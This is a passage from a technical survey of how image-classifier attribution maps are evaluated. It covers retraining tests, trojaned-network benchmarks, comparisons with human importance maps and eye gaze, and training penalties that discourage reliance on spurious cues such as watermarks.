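2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
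3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts as a better map.

With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet photographs, the results were:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Input gradient | 66.75% |
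| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

The three standard methods did worse than a random choice of pixels. Hooker and colleagues found much the same on two other datasets, of birds and of food, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when they removed only 10% of the pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random by a wide margin. Like SmoothGrad, they make noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the attributions and VarGrad takes their variance.

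Hooker and colleagues also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

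Retraining solves one problem but changes what the test measures, because the networks that ROAR scores are not the network that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, unlike tests that measure one particular model. Suppose again that all the dog pictures in a training set have a watermark and no others do, and that a network relies on it alone. A faithful map then marks only the watermark. After ROAR has erased it, a new network can learn snouts and ears instead, or may learn that dog pictures have a grey patch in that corner. Accuracy stays high, which counts against the map even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed. They argue that testing several levels of removal would reveal this as a sudden drop.

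The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels without using an attribution map. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 70.99% when half of each image was erased as scattered random pixels, and 28.15% when half was erased as one random rectangle. Scattered missing pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

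This suggested that blurring an attribution map, which joins scattered pixels into patches, could improve its score. Song and colleagues blurred the maps and ran ROAR again. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add any information about the network, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and levels of removal. On ROAD, a later variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults, it improved the result in 78 of 81. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the changes were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR result to the level of Grad-CAM.

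Song and colleagues also give a proof using two-pixel images in which only the first pixel predicts the label. The original map marks one pixel or the other, depending on the model. A processing step then always ranks the first pixel higher. The new map contains no information about the model, but it gets a better score because ROAR now always deletes the informative pixel.

These results make the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. The shape of the holes may therefore explain some of the gap of more than 50 points. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes other variants of the test, which researchers developed partly because filling every hole with one fixed value caused other problems.

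### Planted triggers

Another approach is to build a network for which the correct map is known in advance. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) used "trojaned" networks, which are trained to give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. When the trigger decides the output, a faithful map should highlight it. Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library by the average difference per pixel between each map and a correct map with 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else.

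Most of the methods usually beat an edge detector, but nearly all of them usually did worse than a blank map. Only occlusion, the sliding-square method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013, consistently did better than the blank map.

A map can be useful and still do worse than a blank one. Suppose that a trigger covers 5% of the image. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and correct on the rest, so its average error is 0.05. A map that gives the trigger 1 and everything else 0.1 has an average error of 0.095, even though anyone could see the trigger on it. Casper himself notes that a map can be informative without covering the whole trigger and nothing else. He adds that beating the blank map doesn't show much either, since a single highlighted pixel on the trigger would be enough. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for occlusion than against the other methods.

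Occlusion also has an advantage here that it may lack elsewhere, because a trigger is a compact patch that decides the output alone, and covering it changes the score sharply. In the four-region classifier, occlusion is right about the watermark, which works like a trigger, but it misses the snout and ears.

Casper objects more broadly to attribution, arguing that developers could find the same features by examining how a model responds to test images. The copyright tags on the horse photographs are a counterexample, because people had worked with those pictures for years without noticing what the maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues revealed. The maps raised a suspicion that could then be tested with a simple edit, and a map doesn't have to be perfectly faithful to be useful in this way.

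### Whether maps help people

Even a faithful map may not help the person reading it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) treat understanding a model as being able to predict what it will do. They tested how much different attribution methods helped 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios, and found that the benefit varied widely between scenarios. They concluded that, besides improving the scores of existing methods, researchers should develop explanations that give people other kinds of information.

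Asking people to predict a model's output tests their understanding better than asking them to rate a map, because their predictions can be checked against the actual output. Some studies use tasks that fall between the two. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants heat maps of photographs with at least two objects and asked them to choose the object the model was focusing on. Selvaraju and colleagues used a similar task to test Grad-CAM. The correct answer is the object the researchers made the map to explain. But if a model recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map would highlight the tag and participants would have to guess, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the horse would lead them to the correct answer.

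In medicine, people usually hope that saliency maps will help doctors notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain the information doctors would need to do this. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital and from hospitals in California and Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the model and the site, so a warning would have been useful.

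They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. If wrong decisions came from using the wrong part of the image, they should have a lower E than correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues measured this as the probability that a correct decision has a higher E than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For reported findings at the original hospital, Grad-CAM maps gave a probability of 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. With the model's confidence in place of E, measured as the distance of its class score from the decision threshold, the probabilities were 0.646 and 0.660.

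Adding E to a warning system based on confidence made almost no difference, and the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. In Hanoi it made the warnings for the convolutional network worse. At the original hospital, reports with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, so the combined system learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such reports were wrong less often. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of that network's reports with the highest confidence, the share of false reports in Hanoi fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. When they kept the half with the most concentrated maps, it fell only to 50.3%.

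Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test on both networks, so passing is weak evidence that a map can flag errors. This is partly because the map isn't independent of the prediction. The convolutional network has the final layers that CAM requires, so its class activation map is the class score divided among the cells. Concentration on the chest is also a crude measure. A network can use the correct part of a lung and still misclassify the image, and a faithful map then looks just like the map of a correct decision. Radiologists didn't read the maps in this study, and they might notice things that E misses. But the maps located findings less precisely than radiologists did. Across 520 findings, the highest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the points radiologists marked as most representative.

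Fel, who also worked on the experiments of Colin and colleagues, considers two explanations for why maps help so little in complex cases. One is that maps show where a model finds its evidence but not what it detects there. The other is that models may need to reason more like people before their explanations can help people much.

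## Human importance maps, and how models' maps compare with them

To find out whether a model reasons like a person, researchers need to map which parts of an image each of them uses. They can compute a model's map from its input gradients, but they have to infer a human importance map from what people recognise, choose or look at. These measurements can give quite different maps.

### What people recognise, choose and look at

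The Bubbles method from vision science works much like RISE. An experimenter covers a photograph except for a few round openings in random places, and records whether a participant recognises the object. After many trials, a region gets a high value if people were right more often when they could see it. Because the experimenter decides what is visible, a high value is evidence that seeing the region causes recognition.

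The Bubbles method needs many trials. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) made Bubbles maps for 40 photographs, using 50 masks per photograph and 18 repetitions, which took about 36,000 trials. They also mention a criticism that small random openings test features in isolation and can miss combinations. For example, if people had to see both of an animal's eyes to recognise it, few masks would reveal both.

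Clicktionary is a two-player game in which one player selects parts of a photograph and the other, who sees only those parts on a blank canvas, tries to name the object as quickly as possible. In the resulting importance map, each pixel's value is the probability that players select it. The selecting player sees the whole photograph, so the map records which parts people judge to be informative, and those judgments may be wrong.

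Eye fixations show where people look and for how long, and they depend on the task as well as the picture. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 49 students as they viewed the same 200 photographs. One group described each scene, while the other said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The two groups' average fixation maps had a correlation of only 0.66. Anyone who compares a classifier with fixation maps should therefore check whether the viewers were trying to identify the object.

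Object outlines and boxes are the easiest maps to obtain because many datasets already include them, but they give every part of the object the same value. They work well for exposing a cue outside the object. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the colour indicated the digit and another on images where the colour was random. The pixel with the highest input gradient fell on the digit in 69.9% of the test images for the network trained with random colours, but in only 4.8% for the other network. An outline can't expose a cue that is part of the object, as when a network identifies apples only by their red colour.

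Muzellec and colleagues tested how well outlines account for human recognition. Participants saw a picture for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. With the background removed, they were right 93% of the time, but the difficult pictures were often not the ones people had found difficult with the background present (the correlation between the two sets of accuracies was 0.38). With masks based on Bubbles maps, at one of the sizes tested, participants were right less often (83%), but the correlation was higher (0.56). The outline contains enough information to recognise the object, but the Bubbles maps are a better guide to what people use in the complete photograph.

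### The ClickMe game

Clicktionary produced maps for only a few hundred images, because it was hard to find pairs of players. ClickMe replaces the second player with a neural network. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, describe a round of the game:

1. The player sees an ImageNet photograph with the name of its category above it.
2. From the first click until the end of the round, the game marks a patch of 14 by 14 pixels wherever the cursor goes.
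3. The network receives only the marked parts of the image, with each patch enlarged to 21 by 21 pixels, and tries to identify the object.
4. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five guesses, or after 7 seconds. The player earns points for the time left.

The game attracted 1,235 players, who made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, an average of about 2.4 per image, so most images have maps from very few people. Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from all rounds, including the 47% in which the network failed to recognise the object in time. The ClickMe maps correlated strongly with Clicktionary maps of the same images. This suggests that replacing the human partner with a network made little difference, even though players could in principle have learned to mark whatever this network responded to.

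Players nearly always marked the faces of animals, even on snakes, where the face isn't prominent. On vehicles, they favoured the front and parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits. The time limit may have encouraged them to choose small, familiar parts. A network that recognised zebras by the stripes on their flanks could score badly against a map that highlights the face, although stripes are good evidence of a zebra.

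Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the marked parts were enough for recognition. They gave 120 people about half a second per image to decide whether it contained an animal. A mask left a randomly chosen share of each image's most important pixels visible. Half of the participants saw masks based on ClickMe maps, and the others saw masks based on maps from Salicon, a dataset of where people move a mouse while viewing pictures without a task. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, but the Salicon group needed the whole image. This is good evidence that people chose useful parts. However, a face is enough to tell an animal from a non-animal, so the test doesn't show that the maps include the details that distinguish one breed of dog from another.

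### From pixels to named parts

A dog's snout is in a different place in every photograph, so averaging maps pixel by pixel blurs the parts together. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, instead use a segmentation model, a program that outlines named parts such as "mane" or "eyes". For part k, which covers n_k pixels, they add up the attributions A_p inside the outline and divide by the number of pixels:

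ā_k = |(1/n_k) · Σ_p A_p|.

They then average this value over many images to make a segment attribution table. In one test, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to some of the zebra photographs. In one table, the watermark had a mean attribution of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

These numbers are averages per pixel, which favour small parts with concentrated attributions. If the watermark covers 500 pixels and the mane 3,000, their totals are 6.75 and 15.3, so the mane accounts for more of the score even though the watermark ranks higher in the table. Positive and negative attributions within a part also cancel, so a part with strong but mixed effects can rank near the bottom.

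Hinns and Martens varied the share of zebra photographs that had a watermark. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once the share reached 15%, while accuracy on the test images stayed fairly stable until it passed 25%. As the share grew further, the watermark's average rank among the parts changed only from about 2.3 to 1.5, but its effect on accuracy rose from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. The ranking was therefore useful for detecting the watermark's influence early, but it was a poor measure of how much the decision depended on the watermark.

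Maps of parts also reveal that there may be no single correct answer to compare a model with. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a network on the same photographs to recognise smiles. They checked how often the highest point of each copy's Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth or nose:

| Network | Accuracy | Highest point on the mouth | Highest point on the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% |
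| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% |

Network B would score very low against a human map that marked only the mouth. But people can also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes, so a low score wouldn't prove that the network had learned a spurious cue.

### Map agreement

Comparisons of this kind usually rely on the rank correlation between two maps, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. People's maps also differ from each other, so researchers divide by the agreement among people:

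map agreement = (average rank correlation between the model's and people's maps) / (average rank correlation between two groups of people).

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) estimated how well people agree in ClickMe by randomly splitting the players into two halves 1,000 times and comparing the maps from each half. The average correlation between halves was 0.66, so a network whose maps correlate with the human maps at 0.33 on average has a map agreement of 50%.

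Map agreement depends heavily on the attribution method. Suppose that people give the four regions of the dog picture the weights 4, 3, 1 and 0:

| Region | Human weight | Input gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| snout | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ears | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| tail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| watermark | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Rank correlation with the human weights** | | **−0.95** | **−0.32** |

Both maps describe the same classifier on the same picture. Part of the disagreement is real, because the classifier relies on the watermark and people don't. The rest is an artifact of saturation, which reduces the gradient to 0 at the snout and ears.

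Deleting the watermark term from the classifier raises the correlation to 0.95 for integrated gradients, but only to −0.26 for the input gradient. The classifier now uses only the dog, and at least half of its score still depends on the snout and ears, yet its gradient map disagrees with the human map. Low agreement between the maps can therefore mean that the model uses different features from people, or that the attribution method misses the features they share.

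The 0.66 isn't a true maximum either, because each half of the players produces a noisier map than all of them together, and noise in both halves lowers the correlation. Muzellec and colleagues use standard corrections for this in their own behavioural data. Applied to ClickMe, these corrections give the complete human maps a reliability of 2 × 0.66 / (1 + 0.66), or about 0.80. A noiseless model could then reach a correlation of about √0.80, or 0.89. Dividing by 0.89 instead of 0.66 would lower every network's map agreement by about a quarter, without changing how the networks rank.

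### More accurate networks, lower agreement

Fel and colleagues computed input-gradient maps for 84 networks and compared them with ClickMe maps of ImageNet photographs. The set included convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained partly without labels, and networks trained to resist noise or adversarial changes (small alterations designed to cause errors). People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings.

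DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the highest map agreement, at 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy in the comparison, 85.8%, but its map agreement was only 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, whose accuracy was 63%. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with the smaller set of Clicktionary maps and in an experiment in which people detected animals in partly hidden images.

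As a control that uses no network, Fel and colleagues also compared the average of all the ClickMe maps with the human map for each photograph. This average is brightest near the centre because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with the human maps better than the average did. Small differences between networks are therefore hard to interpret, since a network can gain agreement just by having larger gradients near the centre.

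Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the work to newer models from TIMM, a public library covering about a decade of image classifiers. They tested hundreds of these models for accuracy and for how well the models predict the activity of neurons in monkeys, and also compared models from the library with ClickMe maps. Agreement with the human maps rose with accuracy, peaked at an adversarially trained wide ResNet-50, and then dropped steeply. The best model accounted for about 50% of the variance in the human maps. This isn't directly comparable with DenseNet121's 38%, because the 2025 paper averaged gradients to produce the models' maps, as SmoothGrad does.

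The analysis also found that training data and training methods were related to map agreement among the less accurate models, but not among the more accurate ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how to choose a current model that agrees better with people, although harmonization, which trains a network to bring its maps closer to human importance maps, can raise agreement directly.

### Different features or different gradients?

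Linsley, Feng and Serre conclude that the most accurate networks use visual strategies that people don't, such as relying on background textures. The trend in the maps fits this explanation, but the four-region example suggests another. If larger networks learn more features that can replace one another, a small change to any one of them will have little effect on the score. Sensitivity would then fall at the snout and ears even if the network relied on them as much as before.

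Noise is a second possible cause. Human maps are smooth because players paint with large patches, while gradient maps are speckled, and speckle lowers the score in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Networks with less noisy gradients would score higher for that reason alone. This might help explain why a network with adversarial training came first in 2025, since such training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in the image. But Linsley, Feng and Serre smoothed the gradients and still found that agreement fell among the most accurate models, so noise is unlikely to account for the whole trend, though smoothing does little about saturation.

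The network's design can also affect the gradient map. Bang and colleagues computed maps for 195 ImageNet classifiers and measured how much the highlighted pixels overlapped with the boxes around the objects. With input gradients, vision transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues warn that the two designs aren't directly comparable because the transformers' maps consisted of rectangular blocks that followed the patches into which the model cuts the image. The attribution method also affected overlap, even when the design stayed the same. Overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they applied to the 150 models with convolutional layers. Two measures of agreement ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

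Evidence from the brain supports the view that the features themselves have changed, because it doesn't depend on attribution maps of the networks. Linsley, Feng and Serre also examined how well networks predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. Predictions improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then got worse for more accurate networks. EVA-02, a model from 2023 that outperformed people on one version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Predicting neurons differs from using the same pixels as people to make a decision, so the similar trends in the two measures may not have the same cause.

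The fall in agreement between gradient maps and human maps is well supported, but the claim that accurate networks rely on different parts of the object is less certain. A stronger test of that claim would be to compute occlusion or integrated-gradients maps for the same networks and check whether agreement still falls.

### Showing people a model's most important pixels

Muzellec and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a human importance map. They show people only the pixels that a model's attribution map ranks highest, and check whether people then find the same images easy or difficult as they do with complete photographs. Their procedure, called MAPS, has four steps:

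1. Measure how often people recognise the object in each complete photograph.
2. Find the network whose accuracy across the images is most similar to theirs.
3. Compute attribution maps for that network and hide everything except the top-ranked pixels, such as the top 10%.
4. Show the masked images to people and compare their accuracy, image by image, with the results from step 1.

Muzellec and colleagues studied 11 networks and 12 attribution methods. They found that changing the method altered a map far more than retraining the same network from a new random start. To choose a method, they masked images according to one network's maps and tested whether the masked images that were hard for that network were also hard for a second one. The average correlation differed little between methods, ranging from 0.66 for the deconvnet to 0.73 for Noise Tunnel Saliency, a gradient method that uses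 noisy copies of the image.

ConvNeXt was the network that behaved most like people on the complete images, so the best combination was ConvNeXt with Noise Tunnel Saliency. People saw masks from only two of the 132 combinations, this one and ConvNeXt with the deconvnet, and on only 40 images. When the best combination left 5% of the pixels visible, people were right 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were more accurate than with Bubbles masks. The pattern of which images they found easy or difficult was also somewhat closer to the pattern for complete photographs, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

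Muzellec and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt on the masked images. They report that its accuracies matched people's better with the best method's masks than with the worst method's (p = 0.009). But the test statistic they give, t = 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.06, so the evidence that MAPS can pick out the more human-like explanation is weaker than it first appears. If people classify the masked images accurately, the visible pixels are enough for them, but they may use other pixels when they can see the whole photograph. For example, someone could recognise a dog from its tail when nothing else is visible, but never look at the tail in the full photograph.

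The more accurate of the 11 networks were also more consistent with people in which images they found easy or difficult, with a correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and consistency. Muzellec and colleagues found a similar relationship on ImageNet. This is compatible with the falling map agreement, because two observers can struggle with the same photographs while using different features. A small, dark or half-hidden animal, for example, is difficult for almost any observer. Error consistency, which allows for each observer's accuracy, is a stricter test of whether two observers make the same mistakes.

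In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, ConvNeXt's gradient maps agreed poorly with ClickMe. In MAPS, however, ConvNeXt matched people's behaviour most closely, and people could recognise most objects from the pixels it ranked highest. Highlighted pixels can therefore be useful to people even when they agree poorly with the parts people choose.

### Comparisons with eye movements

Two studies from 2026 compared models' importance maps with where people look. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) used chest X-rays and images of birds and of faces showing emotions. It tested a vision transformer, ResNet-50 and Vision Mamba. Vision Mamba is a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer that doesn't use attention. None of the models was trained on the gaze data.

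They turned every map into a distribution that adds up to 1 and compared the distributions in several ways. Jensen–Shannon similarity measures how much two distributions overlap and equals 1 for identical maps. Pearson correlation measures whether the high and low values occur in the same places. Each table cell gives the similarity followed by the correlation. The ResNet-50 maps come from Score-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that uses changes in the score instead of gradients. The maps for the other two models come from versions of LRP.

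| Test images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.34, 0.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.74, 0.35 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.82, −0.01 |
| Faces | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.36, −0.11 |

On the X-rays, Vision Mamba ranks first by similarity and last by correlation. This can happen when the gaze map and the model's map are both widely spread, because they then overlap even if they emphasize different regions. For example, if the gaze map over four regions is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and the model's map is (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), the similarity is 0.985 but the correlation is 0. Stefani and colleagues interpret the X-ray result as a map that covers the right area but gives the wrong emphasis within it. A map spread almost evenly over the X-ray could produce similar numbers if the doctors' gaze was also widely spread.

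Differences between architectures are also hard to separate from differences between attribution methods. For ResNet-50 on the X-rays, the correlation with gaze was 0.35 with Score-CAM but 0.15 with Grad-CAM, slightly below the transformer's 0.16. It is therefore unclear from these data whether the convolutional network or the transformer is closer to people on these images. The more accurate model was also not always closer to people. When Stefani and colleagues froze most of the transformer's weights during training on the X-rays, its accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, while its similarity to gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65. But its correlation with gaze fell from 0.16 to −0.04.

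Christian and colleagues controlled the architecture more tightly, although they used attention weights from captioning models rather than attribution maps from classifiers. They combined two image encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with two text generators, an LSTM (an older design that processes words one at a time) and a transformer. They trained all four models on the same data with the same settings. Models with an LSTM matched human gaze 81% to 89% as well as people matched each other, compared with 47% to 74% for models with a transformer generator. The transformer generators did worse even though Christian and colleagues used the best-matching set of each one's 32 sets of attention weights. With either generator, the convolutional encoder did better than the vision transformer.

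Percentages from different studies can't be compared directly, because they depend on how the researchers measure agreement among people. Christian and colleagues compared individuals, whose gaze maps had an average correlation of 0.27 in the task about other people's attention. The convolutional model with an LSTM had a correlation of 0.24 with the viewers in that task, or 89% of the human level. DenseNet121 had almost the same raw correlation with the ClickMe maps, about 0.25, but Fel and colleagues divided it by the higher agreement between groups of players and got 38%.

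The captioning models that best matched people's gaze, two LSTMs, changed their maps less than people did when the task changed. Their maps for describing a scene correlated at 0.75 and 0.77 with their maps for saying what someone was paying attention to, compared with 0.66 for the viewers' average maps. The two transformer generators' maps changed more than people's, with correlations of about 0.34 and 0.35. The LSTMs' attention was also spread more widely over the image, which may have helped it overlap with many viewers' gaze without capturing what any of them were looking for.

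## Training a model not to use marked regions

An attribution map can reveal that a classifier relies on a watermark, but it doesn't change the classifier. Explanation-constrained training does, by adding a term to the training loss that depends on the model's own attribution map. In its simplest form, people mark the regions that shouldn't matter, and the added term penalises attribution there. Each training step then has four parts:

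1. Run the network on a batch of images and compute the ordinary loss from the labels.
2. Compute an attribution map for each image, such as the input gradient.
3. Square the map's values inside the marked regions, add them up, multiply by a chosen strength and add the result to the loss.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the total.

The last part requires a second derivative. The map already consists of rates of change with respect to the pixels, and the program must now compute how those rates change with each weight. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) measured the extra time and memory on a small network for handwritten digits. One pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty and 11.2 seconds with a penalty on input gradients, and peak memory rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes. On large networks, the extra memory can force researchers to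 train with much smaller batches.

### The "right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, minimised

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk · log ŷ_nk + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i².

Here n runs over the images, k over the categories and d over the numbers that make up an image. The network gives category k the probability ŷ_nk, and y_nk is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the correct category has a high probability. In the second term, A_nd is 1 where someone has marked part of the image as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so only gradients in the marked regions contribute to this term. The third term discourages large weights θ_i.

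The second term adds up the log-probabilities of all the categories, which keeps the penalty active on confident predictions. Suppose there are two categories and "dog" has a probability of 0.99. Raising the dog score increases the log-probability of "dog" at a rate of only 0.01 but lowers that of "cat" at a rate of 0.99. But if both categories have a probability of 0.5, the two rates cancel, and the penalty has no effect on that image.

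Choosing λ₁ is hard because the images set aside for tuning usually contain the same misleading cue as the training images, so using the cue improves accuracy on them. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but that a much larger λ₁ made the network's predictions no better than guessing.

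They also considered requiring large gradients in relevant regions but decided against it, because a relevant input should often have a small gradient when the image is far from the decision boundary, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. The first reason applies to the snout and ears in the four-region example, which matter even though their gradients are 0. Some later methods nevertheless reward attribution on the parts people choose.

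To see what the penalty does to the watermark, let its weight be w instead of a fixed 2:

f = 3·min(1, snout + ears) + tail + w·watermark.

If the penalty uses the gradient of the score instead of the log-probabilities, it equals λw², which is 4 when w is 2 and λ is 1. Its derivative with respect to w is 2λw, so the penalty pushes w down, less strongly as w shrinks. The cross-entropy pushes w up as long as the watermark helps classify the training photographs. If that upward push is 0.2, w settles at 0.1. A photograph with all four regions then scores 4.1 instead of 6, and one with only the watermark scores 0.1 instead of 2.

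The snout and ears keep their 3 points because nobody marked them. If the classifier hadn't yet learned to use them, lowering w would increase the cross-entropy, and the classifier would have to learn to use other evidence. This calculation assumes that the watermark acts through a single weight, so the classifier can't lower the gradient by saturating instead of lowering w.

### Planted cues and alternative rules

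Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a version of a standard set of handwritten digits with a 4 by 4 grey swatch in a random corner of each image. The swatch's shade indicates the digit in the training images, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9, but is random in the test images. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits but only 55% on Decoy MNIST, despite 99.6% training accuracy. When Ross and colleagues marked the swatches and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on the ordinary digits. This is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed, because the swatch is useless on the test images. However, the case is easy because there is only one small cue, it never overlaps the digit, and the masks mark it exactly.

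In a second task, images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours could be classified by either of two rules. In one category, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Images in the other category met neither condition. The network learned the corner rule every time Ross and colleagues trained it. Penalising gradients at the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead, though this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty marked images (0.2%) were enough if every training batch included some of them. With intermediate numbers of marked images or penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of both rules.

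Marks can also reduce the number of training images a network needs. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Penalising only the corners lowered accuracy when the training set was small, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

The same loss can search for alternative rules when nobody has marked anything. Ross and colleagues call this "find-another-explanation":

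1. Train a network without marks.
2. In each training image, mark every input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing.

On the colour task, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy maps and low accuracy, which suggests that no third rule was available. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits, but the last one had begun to use the swatches again in some images. The procedure cannot determine which rule is right. If the first network recognises dogs by their snouts, the procedure may push the second toward the watermark, so an expert still has to choose between the networks.

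### Contextual decomposition and skin lesions

Rieger and colleagues penalised a measure of contribution instead of sensitivity. Contextual decomposition splits each class score into two parts, β for the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and γ for everything else. It carries both parts forward through the network layer by layer, and at the end they add up to the score. For the watermark in the original four-region classifier, β would be 2 and γ would be 4. The added loss is

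λ · Σ_S |β_S − target_S|,

where S runs over the chosen groups and the target for a spurious cue is 0. In practice, Rieger and colleagues first convert the β values with a softmax.

Because the method computes β during the forward pass, training doesn't need a second derivative. It can also save time and memory when only the last layers of a network are trained. But when every layer of the small digit network was trained, the method took 17.1 seconds per pass and used 0.068 gigabytes of memory, both more than the gradient penalty. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that contextual decomposition needs a separate rule for each type of layer, which may rule out networks that use attention.

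Their main test used photographs of skin lesions from a collection called ISIC. About half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch, and none of the malignant images do. A program marked the patches by dividing each image into segments and selecting those that differed strongly from light skin in colour. F1, which combines how many malignant lesions a model finds with how often its warnings are right, came out as follows on the test images:

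| Training | F1, images without patches | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ordinary, patched images left out | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The gain over leaving out the patched images is only 0.02, averaged over three runs. The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings. The dataset also has no malignant lesions next to patches, so the test omits the case that matters most in a clinic.

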